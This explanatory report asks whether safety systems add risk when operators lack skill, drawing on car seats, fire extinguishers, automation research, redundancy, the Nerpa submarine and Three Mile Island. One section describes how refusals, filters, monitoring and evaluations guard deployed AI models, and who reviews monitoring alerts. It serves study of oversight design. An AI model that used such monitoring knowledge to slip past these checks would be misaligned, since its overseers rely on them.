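# Whether complex safety systems add risk when operators lack the skill to run them

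## What counts as a safety system, and who has to run it?

A **safety system** is equipment, software or a procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Smoke detectors, lifeboats, reactor shutdown systems and pre-flight checklists are all examples. Many safety systems are useless until someone sets them up, operates them or responds to them, and that person may not know how. The system may then fail when people need it, or cause harm itself. Aboard the Russian submarine Nerpa in 2008, gas from the fire-suppression system killed 20 people although there was no fire. The question is therefore whether a safety system can raise the total risk to the people it should protect if its operators lack the skill to run it.

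A similar worry now applies to artificial intelligence. Companies that use AI models receive or have to build tools to keep the models from doing harm, and their staff may never have run such tools.

Engineers often define the term more narrowly. For nuclear reactors, Electropedia's *safety system* (2014), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, covers only systems that shut the reactor down safely, remove leftover heat from its core, or limit the consequences of the faults and accidents its designers planned for. That list doesn't apply to a car seat, but its two purposes, preventing an accident or reducing its harm, are general. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, includes both in its definition of a "safety function", which is whatever has to happen so that a specified hazardous event does not occur, or does less damage if it does (IEC, 2022).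 In one of its examples, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from bursting.

A **demand** is an occasion when someone needs a safety system to work. The pressure reaching 2.6 bar is a demand on the valve, and a crash is a demand on a seat belt. Some systems work continuously, such as an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces parts of an IEC standard, contrasts these with anti-lock brakes, which act only on demand. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts a control system in the "low demand" class if it has to act no more than once a year, and expresses its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Low demand is bad for skill, because a person can look after such a system for years without ever needing it to work.

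A worker's mistakes can remove most of a safety system's benefit. Suppose, as IEC does, that a plant with no safety function would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years. A function with a "risk reduction" of 80 fails on 1 demand in 80, which stretches the interval to about 800 years. Now suppose (this is not IEC's example) that a worker also has to open the valve, and gets it wrong one time in ten. The chance of failure on demand rises from about 1% to about 11%, and the interval shrinks to some 90 years. The plant is still much safer than it was with no valve. The system could make the plant less safe only if it brought some danger of its own, and then the worker would have to get a minimum share of demands right for the valve to be worth having.

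### The jobs that need skill

The worker in that example is an **operator**, meaning the person or crew who must set up, run or respond to a safety system. Operators include parents using car seats and shifts in control rooms. They can have three different jobs, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another.

One job is setting the system up, as with a child car seat. In the summer of 2011, trained technicians inspected 4,167 child restraints across the United States and interviewed the drivers. From this survey, NHTSA (2015), the US road safety agency, estimated that 46% of car seats and booster seats had at least one misuse, meaning a fault in fitting the seat or strapping in the child that may reduce protection in a crash. The estimate was 61% for forward-facing car seats, which have a harness and a tether to get right, and 24% for backless boosters, which mainly lift the child so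 that the ordinary belt fits. The most common fault in forward-facing seats was a fit so loose that the technician could push the seat more than 2 inches sideways.

The drivers mostly had no idea. Nearly three quarters said they were confident or very confident that they had done it correctly, and 45% of those confident drivers had made at least one of the errors, which is practically the rate for everybody. (The survey counted faults and not injuries, so it leaves open how much protection the faulty seats still gave.)

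A **misconfiguration** is a setting that stops a safety system from doing what its owner believes it does, such as a loose car seat that the driver believes is tight. Computer security uses the word more broadly. One of the definitions in NIST's *misconfiguration*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers any incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities, whatever the owner believes. The owner's belief matters because someone who doesn't know that the smoke detector has no battery won't buy one, or even sleep with the door open as a precaution.

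People other than operators also make mistakes in setting up safety systems. IEC summarises a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed, in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. In total, 65% of the failures had a primary cause that arose before the system entered service, while operation and maintenance accounted for 15%. The sample is small, but it is a useful check on the habit of blaming the people closest to an incident.

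Another job is operating the system in an emergency, as when someone uses a fire extinguisher. In *Ordinary People and Effective Operation of Fire Extinguishers*, Poole, Notarianni and colleagues (2012) asked 276 people to put out a controlled propane fire with an extinguisher, first with no guidance and then again after a short briefing. On the first attempt, 98% discharged the extinguisher, after 13 seconds on average, but only 72% aimed at the base of the flames, and only 48% kept spraying after the flames disappeared, as is needed to stop the fire from starting again. After the briefing, everyone discharged the extinguisher, in about 7 seconds, while 93% aimed at the base and 83% kept spraying.

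These numbers are encouraging, but there are some reasons for caution. The participants came from two university campuses, knew what to expect and were in no danger. They used the same device on both attempts, so part of the gain may be due to practice. An association of fire equipment manufacturers also sponsored the study.

The test also didn't cover whether people can judge, before pulling the pin, if the extinguisher is big enough for the fire. *The Role of Suppression Performance Information* (2025) examined that judgment in online experiments with 411 people, using videos of a living-room fire that grew in stages. Each participant had an extinguisher with one of three ratings and judged when they would stop trying to use it. Participants with a larger extinguisher did not persist longer, as they should have, even when told how much agent it held, its range and its equivalent volume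 of water. A difference appeared only after participants learned how extinguishers of different ratings compare. So a person who can operate an extinguisher correctly may still stay too long in a burning room.

The remaining job is acting on a warning. A carbon monoxide alarm detects a gas that people cannot see or smell, but the household has to respond when it sounds. The *carbon monoxide fact sheet* from CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, tells people to go outside at once and call the emergency services, without looking for the source. City of Madison's *Carbon Monoxide Alarms* instead tells the household to check first whether anyone has a headache, nausea or dizziness. If anyone does, everyone should leave and call 911. If not, the residents do not need to call yet, and should turn off gas appliances and open the windows.

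Madison's reason is that alarms often sound well before the gas reaches a life-threatening level, and its rule presumably saves the fire brigade some journeys. But the rule makes residents diagnose themselves, which someone with a mild headache at two in the morning may not do well. The federal rule requires almost no judgement but leads to more call-outs, including some for a **false alarm**, a warning (or, with software, a block) triggered by harmless activity.

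### Systems that work without their user

Some safety systems need little or no action from the user. In a crash, a sensor detects the sudden deceleration and the airbag inflates in a fraction of a second, far too quickly for the driver to play any part. A lifeboat, by contrast, depends on the ship's crew, who must get the passengers into it, lower it and release it in the right order, possibly in the dark and on a ship that is leaning over.

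Nuclear engineers have had to draw this contrast carefully, because "passive safety" is a selling point for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a passive component as one that needs no external input to operate. Such a component relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and stored energy, so neither a power cut nor a person's failure to act can disable it, though it can still break or be sabotaged. Passive is also stricter than automatic. An airbag works without any action by its user, but it depends on an electrical signal, so it would not obviously count as passive by this definition.

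The same document describes cases in between by their "grace period", which is how long a plant stays safe after an accident without anyone having to act. A lifeboat has almost none, while a reactor that can cool itself for about a day gives its operators time to think or to call someone who knows more.

The skill needed to operate a safety system does not depend on how complicated the device is. An airbag contains sensors, electronics and an explosive charge, but its user needs no skill in a crash, while a lifeboat is a boat on ropes or hooks and needs a drilled crew. The IAEA also distinguishes a "simplified" safety system, which has as few components as possible, from a "foolproof" one, which stays safe whatever well-meaning mistakes people make. For unskilled operators, the complexity that matters is in what they have to know and do. Designers and repairers have to deal with the complexity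 inside the device. A system that is automatic in an emergency may still need setting up, and a parent who straps a rear-facing baby seat in front of a live airbag has made a dangerous mistake.

### Who runs the safety systems of an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants usually passes from a developer to a deployer. The **developer** is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The **deployer** is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work or in a product, such as a bank whose analysts use a model or a shop that builds a customer-service assistant on one.

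European law draws nearly the same line. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name; a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. The shop that sells an assistant under its own brand may therefore be its legal provider, even though it trained no model. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to say how much control over outsourced development makes a company a provider. The Act also uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others. Here, as above, "operator" means the person or crew who handles the safety system, and they may work for either company.

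Four kinds of safety system matter most here. The first is **refusal**, in which a model declines a request because of its training or instructions, as when a chatbot will not write a computer virus. The developer trains the general refusal behavior into the model. The deployer can add rules in the written instructions that accompany each conversation, for example that a bank's assistant should not discuss medicines.

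A **filter**, also called a guardrail, is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block or flag them. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes traditional filters as looking at prompts and responses one at a time. Developers normally set up filters around their own models and adjust them after release. A deployer can add another filter around its product, and then has to decide what it should catch and how sensitive it should be.

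**Monitoring** automatically reviews a model's recorded activity and flags signs of misuse or unauthorised action to people. It exists because some misuse shows only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of somebody who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. The developer normally builds the detection software, but the people who receive the flags may work for the deployer.

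An **evaluation** tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves in a prepared environment, such as a list of questions or a mock computer network. Developers normally set up evaluations before they release a model, as Anthropic says it does, and outside testers and deployers can run their own. Evaluations count as safety systems because people rely on the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, although an evaluation doesn't block anything by itself.

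Monitoring has recently moved towards the deployer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that customers can keep the activity records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software still does the detecting. At the system's launch in November, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported that when the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it. When customers reach the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

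Anthropic says that a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and that many customers in regulated industries needed the reviewer to be one of their own employees. Their staff already have the training and clearance to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. That is a good reason to let them read the transcripts, but a weaker reason to think they will recognise an attack, because someone can be allowed to see a file without being able to interpret it.

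The jobs that car seats, extinguishers and alarms involve have rough counterparts in AI. Somebody chooses a filter's sensitivity or builds the mock network, and somebody reads the flag and has to act on it. Emergency work has a less exact counterpart, since a filter, like an airbag, acts without waiting for anyone. The dangers may not match, though. A badly chosen filter setting might only let through what would have got through anyway, leaving the deployer with less protection but no new hazard. Or it might block work that people need, or lead a company to give a model access that it would otherwise have withheld. The other question to settle is whether refusals, filters, monitoring and evaluations can leave a deployer worse off than having none when the people running them lack the skill.

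## How can a safety system add risk?

A safety system can add risk by causing harm directly or because people act differently when it is there. This can happen in six main ways, and operator skill matters a great deal to some of them and hardly at all to others.

### Acting when it should not

A **harmful activation** occurs when a safety system causes harm by acting when it should not, or in a way it should not. Many safety systems contain something dangerous, such as the suffocating gas needed to put out some fires or the explosive charge needed to fill an airbag in time. A faulty sensor or a wrong command can set it off when there is no emergency, as happened with the gas aboard the Nerpa.

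The harm can also build up slowly. Reactors shut themselves down when their instruments detect trouble. Nichols and Wildavsky (1987), in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, accept that a shutdown itself releases no radioactivity, but each one rapidly changes the reactor's temperature and pressure. A regulator told them that a reactor is designed to withstand only a few such shutdowns, and compared frequent ones to using a car's emergency brake for every stop. A shutdown system that reacts to every small deviation could therefore wear out the reactor it protects. Nichols and Wildavsky were arguing against adding safety rules one at a time, and they relied on cases and interviews, so their article is better evidence that such harms can happen than of how often they do.

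Even a good crew cannot prevent a sensor fault, but operators also set systems off by mistake, and then they have to recognise what the system is doing and stop it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, in which the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for climbing away from an abandoned landing and the crew could not work out why the aircraft was resisting their inputs. Better skill should make harmful activations rarer and reduce the loss from each one.

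### Having the system and being unable to use it

When a demand comes, the operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong and do the right thing in time. Good engineering can make the operator more likely to fail at this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on automated industrial plants by a psychologist at University College London, gives the classic explanation. Bainbridge argued that designers often think of operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not automate, typically watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. The operator therefore keeps the hardest part of the job but loses the daily practice that would have prepared them for it.

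An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use. Someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may be a beginner again when it fails, and the failure will probably require unusual actions and better than average skill. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge doubted that people would retain what they were taught in a classroom without practical exercises. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

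The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over seconds after an alarm must make decisions with very little information.

Operators also have trouble monitoring a system when little goes wrong. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which highly motivated people could not keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Having operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than an operator, the company can't sensibly ask the operator to check each decision. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need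 anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Evidence from aviation fits this. According to Olson, as automatic systems took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to act when they should have. Some of them had learned what to do, but a pilot who has practised programming a holding pattern may still be unable to recall how to do it in flight, especially if the need seldom arises. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. These are the usual remedies for human error, and any of them may increase the problem it was supposed to reduce. For example, Bainbridge had already noticed that companies train operators to follow instructions and then depend on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

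Her point about practice applies to any equipment, automated or not, that people seldom use but must use well, such as a lifeboat.

This kind of failure depends almost entirely on skill, but it adds risk only if the system has replaced something better. A person who struggles with a fire extinguisher loses time they could have spent leaving the building. A factory that installs a gas alarm may stop sending someone round with a detector. Otherwise, a badly used system wastes money but doesn't add risk.

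### Taking more risks because the system is there

People may behave more dangerously when they feel protected. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described **risk compensation** as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. For example, a driver who trusts the brakes might drive faster, have to brake hard more often, and so lose some of the protection.

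The best-known version comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied safety features that the US government had made compulsory in cars in the 1960s. These included seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman treated safety as something drivers could trade for other things they wanted, such as speed. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because additional deaths among people outside the cars offset any gain to the people inside. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, countered with other researchers' findings that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

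The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982. In his theory of **risk homeostasis**, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. Peltzman's trade could offset a little of the added safety or a lot, but in Wilde's theory people eventually offset all of it unless something changes their target. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, stress that the target follows from the costs and benefits of behaving more or less cautiously, so it needn't come from a taste for danger, and it should move when those costs and benefits change.

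The main objection is that nobody has found a mechanism that regulates risk the way a thermostat regulates temperature. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal from a research institute funded by American insurers, point out that a thermostat measures the temperature of the room, but an individual driver can't sense the national death rate and correct for it. The rate hasn't stayed constant either. Wilde saw no trend in US traffic deaths per head between 1927 and 1987, but O'Neill and Williams note that the figure fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% after that.

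They accept that people sometimes compensate, and expect it when a feature makes a crash less likely and the driver can feel the difference, as with better brakes or headlights. Drivers can't feel the difference a stronger windscreen makes, and many don't know they have one. This theory claims less than Wilde's but is more useful, because it identifies which equipment to worry about.

Later statistics point to partial compensation at most. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering benefits appeared to swamp it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or none. The effect may also be concentrated in certain people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compared a year of Israeli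 records and found more speeding tickets where cars had the safety systems, but once the researchers took parking tickets into account as a sign of general rule-breaking, the link held only for drivers who had them. (This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the equipment made anyone speed.)

How much people rely on a safety system depends on what they believe about it, and they can trust it without being able to use it, as many drivers did with their car seats.

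### Warnings that crowd out the problem

Alarms take up the operator's attention, which is scarce in an emergency. One fault sets off an alarm, its consequences set off several more, and the operator has to read and rank them all while the fault gets worse. Bainbridge accepted that nobody could watch a large plant without alarms, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. She preferred some automatic analysis of the alarms, although somebody then has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working.

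Displays can also add risk. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Advice from a computer also takes attention. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. In another experiment, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a busy cockpit simulator. An aid may therefore help only when the operator has a lot to do.

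An experienced operator can often tell which of twenty alarms matters and ignore the rest. But skill has limits, and the designer is responsible for the number of alarms and the layout of the screen.

### Parts that interfere or fail together

Engineers justify backups by multiplying the probabilities of failure. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three fail together one time in a thousand. But real parts are seldom fully independent. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, based a warning about nuclear security on this point after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites.

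An extra part can destroy the parts it is supposed to back up. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of the engines on a jumbo jet. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If, for illustration, each engine also has a 1% chance of failing on a flight and the aircraft can fly on one, a single-engine aircraft crashes on 100 flights in 10,000, a two-engine aircraft on about 80, and a three-engine aircraft on about 120. The second engine is a valuable backup, but the third adds almost no further protection and as much danger of fire as the second. This calculation does not take the pilots' skill into account. Sagan says that Boeing used a similar analysis in choosing two engines for the 777.

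Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another, like the engine fire, from failures with a common external cause, such as cold weather that stiffens two seals at once. The two kinds need different remedies, since a fireproof wall between two parts doesn't protect either from the cold. Yellman also thought that an earlier article in the same journal had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

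Safety measures can interfere with each other even when all of them work. Nichols and Wildavsky observe that insulation on hot pipes protects workers from burns but hides cracks from inspectors. During the Three Mile Island accident, security checks delayed experts who were needed at the plant. Reactors also have snubbers, which steady the pipes in an earthquake. An inspector complained that their number had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Heavy use of snubbers makes the piping more rigid, which increases the stress on it in everyday operation. The pipes heat and cool with every start and stop, which happens much more often than an earthquake.

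Sagan's other two mechanisms are changes in people's behaviour. Guards who know that others are on duty may make less effort, which he calls "social shirking". Organisations may also take more risks because they have a backup. He believes NASA and its contractor did so before the Challenger disaster, when a reminder about the second seal helped to persuade managers to launch. He adds that child-proof caps on aspirin led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out. O'Neill and Williams reject that example, citing an official estimate that child-resistant packaging had saved more than 700 children's lives.

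Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell how much shirking matters. In Sagan's illustration, which Bunn (2004) used in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, protection reached about 92% with five guards and then declined slowly. More guards might even make each one braver, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack if they were outgunned.

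In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but Bunn wanted to know how strong the effects are at real sites, and he suggested measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

### Harm from testing and maintenance

Safety equipment that sits idle for years needs testing, and the tests add risks of their own. Nichols and Wildavsky explain that reactor tests often require staff to disconnect circuits or disable some safety systems. The plant is less protected during the test, and it stays less protected afterwards if someone puts a valve back in the wrong position. The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of emergency power for which the operators had disabled automatic shutdown and cooling systems.

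Testing can also wear the equipment out. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the owner offered to run its emergency diesel generators briefly whenever the local grid was on alert, to check that they worked. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, agreed that this was probably the simplest check. But they warned that running the generators without a load could impair their performance in a real emergency, and decided not to require the test.

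In other cases the danger is to the maintenance workers. Regulators wanted a Vermont plant to fill its reactor building with nitrogen when running at high power, so that hydrogen from an accident could not burn. The owner objected that workers would have to wear breathing apparatus in hot, cramped spaces where equipment could snag their air lines. They would also inspect the plant less often and might miss the early signs of an accident.

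A skilled maintenance crew is more likely to put everything back properly, but generators still wear and nitrogen can still suffocate people. Testing less often has a drawback too, because a test may be the only practice the crew gets.

### How much skill is enough?

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends partly on **break-even skill**, the share of demands an operator must handle correctly for a safety system to reduce total risk. Without the system, the expected loss per year is

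D × L

where D is the number of demands a year and L is the loss from each. With the system, it is

D × (1 + b) × (1 − p × e) × L + h × M

Here b is the proportional rise in demands that comes from people relying on the system, p is the share of demands that the operator handles correctly, and e is the system's effectiveness when the operator does so. The last part is the harm that the system itself causes, where h is the number of harmful activations a year and M is the loss from each.

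In an invented example, a demand comes once in ten years (D = 0.1) and causes a loss of 100 units without protection (L = 100). Reliance on the system makes demands 20% more frequent (b = 0.2), and the system prevents 90% of the loss when the operator uses it correctly (e = 0.9). A harmful activation happens once in 20 years (h = 0.05) and causes a loss of 20 units (M = 20).

Without the system, the expected loss is 10 units a year. A trained crew that handles 90% of demands correctly cuts it to 3.28, of which 2.28 comes from demands and 1 from harmful activations. An untrained crew that handles only 20% correctly raises it to 10.84. Setting the two expressions equal gives the break-even skill:

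p = (b + hM / DL) / (e × (1 + b)) = 0.3 / 1.08, or about 28%

If b and h are both zero, the break-even skill is also zero. In this model, incompetence therefore makes the system harmful only when there is also reliance or harmful activation.

With these numbers, the system is also a fairly good choice for an owner who doesn't know how skilled the crew is. It raises the risk only slightly with an untrained crew and cuts it by two thirds with a trained one. If the two are equally likely, the expected loss is about 7 units, well below the 10 expected without the system.

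That changes if unskilled operators also cause more harmful activations. Suppose h rises in proportion to the share of demands the crew mishandles. The untrained crew mishandles eight times as many as the trained one, so its harmful activations rise from one every 20 years to one every 2.5 years. Its expected loss becomes 17.84, and the break-even skill rises from 28% to about 58%. With an even chance of either crew, the expected loss is 10.56, and the owner would do slightly better without the system. Since faulty equipment causes some harmful activations regardless of the crew, the true figure would probably lie between this result and the earlier one.

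The formula can account for distracting warnings with a lower p and for shared failures with a lower e, but it omits the hazards of testing and of interfering parts. Including them takes an extra term, which raises the break-even skill further. The formula also assumes that a mishandled demand does no more harm than an unprotected one, which understates the risk to someone who stays in a burning room to use an extinguisher.

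The rarity of demands matters as much as any of this. If a demand comes once in 100 years instead of once in ten, and nothing else changes, the expected loss without the system is 1 unit a year. Harmful activations alone cause that much loss, so the expected loss would be higher with the system even if the crew never made a mistake. If Bainbridge is right about practice, a crew that waits decades for a demand is unlikely to be nearly that good.

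## What happened when crews could not operate safety equipment in an emergency?

Five accidents are standard examples of crews who could not operate their safety equipment. Lack of skill probably contributed to all five but was seldom the only cause, and some of the crews did roughly what their training or manuals had prepared them to do. Investigators study the occasions when protection failed, so these cases can't show how often crews make mistakes.

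### Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, the Russian submarine Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-extinguishing system flooded two forward compartments with gas. Every compartment of such a submarine has a station that can send Freon into that compartment or the next one, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. The gas puts out a fire by displacing oxygen, so everyone in the compartment must be wearing a breathing set before it arrives. Twenty people died, and about 40 were injured, according to later counts.

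The submarine was carrying 208 people instead of the usual 73 because 127 civilians from the shipyards were aboard to test it. Seventeen of the civilians died (about 13%), as did three of the 81 servicemen (about 4%).

Retired officers quickly blamed inexperience. In The Moscow Times' *Poor Preparation Blamed for Deaths on Sub*, a former commander of the Northern Fleet said that submariners practically sleep in their breathing sets, and that the civilians either could not put theirs on or had no chance to. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, cited a retired captain who called shipyard workers' safety instruction a formality. The captain said the workers often walked around submarines without their sets. The yard had not put a vessel to sea for 15 years, so few of its workers had been on a trial like this one.

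But the gap between the death rates is weak evidence for that explanation. The civilians were using the bow compartment as a bunk room, according to Digges (2011), and the gas came in there. They would probably have died at a higher rate than the sailors even with the same training.

Several survivors also said the alarm sounded only after the gas had started to flow. An engineer in AFP's *Survivors recall panic on deadly Russian submarine* (2008) recalled liquefied gas falling on the men before he heard the alarm and an officer's shout to switch on their breathing apparatus. Some victims were asleep, and rescuers had to break down locked cabin doors to reach others. One officer thought two breaths of the gas were enough, so a trained submariner who woke up in it would not have had much more time to react than a shipyard welder.

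It is also unclear whether everyone had a working set. A former commander of the Black Sea Fleet suggested there may have been too few, while an official on the investigating commission said there were enough for everybody. *Nerpa vs Chakra* (Koroliuk, 2011) repeats a claim that half of the sets did not work. Koroliuk, a veteran submariner, suspects that the novices forgot to start the air supply by first breathing out into the mask, or were unable to do so. If he is right, some people may have died because they lacked a skill that takes minutes to teach.

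The courts never settled who or what released the gas. Within a week, investigators announced that a sailor had set off the system without permission and had confessed. An anonymous source told a Russian newspaper that the sailor, Dmitry Grobov, had entered a false temperature, and that someone had pencilled the access code on the equipment (Digges, 2008). Altair's *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008), a Polish report, gives the alleged temperatures as 78°C on the panel and 30°C in reality. Prosecutors later claimed that Grobov had pressed the buttons out of boredom. They also charged the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev, with failing to train his crew to use the new equipment and to act in emergencies.

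Grobov withdrew his confession, and a jury acquitted both men in September 2011, according to TASS's *Prosecutor office to appeal acquittal in Nerpa nuke submarine case* (2011). Russia's Supreme Court overturned that verdict, but a second jury unanimously acquitted them in April 2013, and prosecutors again promised to appeal. TASS later reported that the first jury acquitted the men because the investigation had failed to prove that human action directly set off the system. This doesn't establish that the equipment was faulty, and outsiders can't check the evidence because the court held its hearings behind closed doors. The newspaper's source also said the submarine's data recorder showed the temperature jumping and the system reacting as programmed. That record could have resulted from either a sailor typing in a false number or a faulty sensor.

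The system's history somewhat supports the second explanation. On older submarines, the gas flowed only when the captain ordered it, while newer systems could switch on automatically. In the first days after the accident, before investigators had accused anyone, a shipyard engineer said that the system had gone off without cause that summer and that the problem had seemed solved. In a letter covered in Interfax's *Amur shipbuilders ask Putin to control Nerpa submarine tragedy case* (2012), shipbuilders alleged that its control system had started itself many times. They were defending the captain, so the engineer's early remark deserves more weight.

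The Naval Submarine League's article and Koroliuk both say the system's instructions were in English because the submarine was meant for the Indian navy. Neither cites a document for this. English instructions would have made the crew's job harder, but they don't explain why the gas was released.

The claim that the system held the wrong gas has better support. TASS reports that the victims were exposed to Freon and tetrachlorethylene, an industrial solvent, and that by 2012 the police were looking for the suppliers. A former medical officer of the fleet named a related solvent, trichloroethylene. Pure Freon can also suffocate people, so the public evidence doesn't show how many of the 20 would have survived with the right gas. If most would have, a dishonest supplier did more harm than any lack of training.

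The Nerpa accident therefore clearly shows that activating a safety system can do harm, but it is weak evidence that the crew's lack of skill was to blame. Inexperience may have raised the death toll, and a sailor's mistake may have started the accident, but the evidence doesn't establish either.

### Three Mile Island

The evidence from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is much better. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Kemeny Commission, examined in detail what the operators saw and did.

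On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of one of the plant's reactors, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

An emergency system automatically began pumping in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. According to the commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

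The operators had a reason for what they did. This type of reactor has a tank called a pressurizer, where a cushion of steam above the water keeps the pressure steady. Operators had learned to hold the water at a set level, because if the tank filled completely ("going solid"), the cushion would disappear and a small disturbance could make the pressure jump. During the accident the level was rising, which normally means that there is too much water. But the pressure had fallen, so water was boiling elsewhere and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. As a result, the gauge the operators trusted most showed plenty of water while the reactor was running out of it.

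The operators did worse than a novice who touched nothing would have done. They had learned a rule that worked in normal operation but was dangerous during a small leak, and nobody had taught them the exception. The commission called their training deficient and some of their procedures inadequate. The instructions for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that water would keep escaping until somebody closed the backup valve.

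The control room made it harder for the operators to discover the mistake. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off the scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Supervisors and engineers who came to take charge were also slow to recognise the damage, so this shift was probably not unusually poor.

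The plant's owner could have been warned, because the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressurizer was rising. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the core might well have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the lesson on to the companies that ran the plants.

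*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the nuclear-energy blog Atomic Insights, goes further in defending the operators and questions who really made the error. The Kemeny Commission gave a similar account of the facts, writing that the operators were "conditioned" to maintain the level, but it rightly counted cutting back the pumps as a wrong action. Whether that action showed a lack of skill depends on whether skill includes knowing things that other people in the industry knew but did not share.

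Nobody died in the accident, and very little radioactive iodine escaped. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, but it never ran again.

The operators wasted most of the emergency pumps' benefit, but the pumps did not make the plant more dangerous than it would have been without them. The relief valve did add a danger. It was meant to protect the cooling system from high pressure, but the system's water escaped through it.

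### Chernobyl

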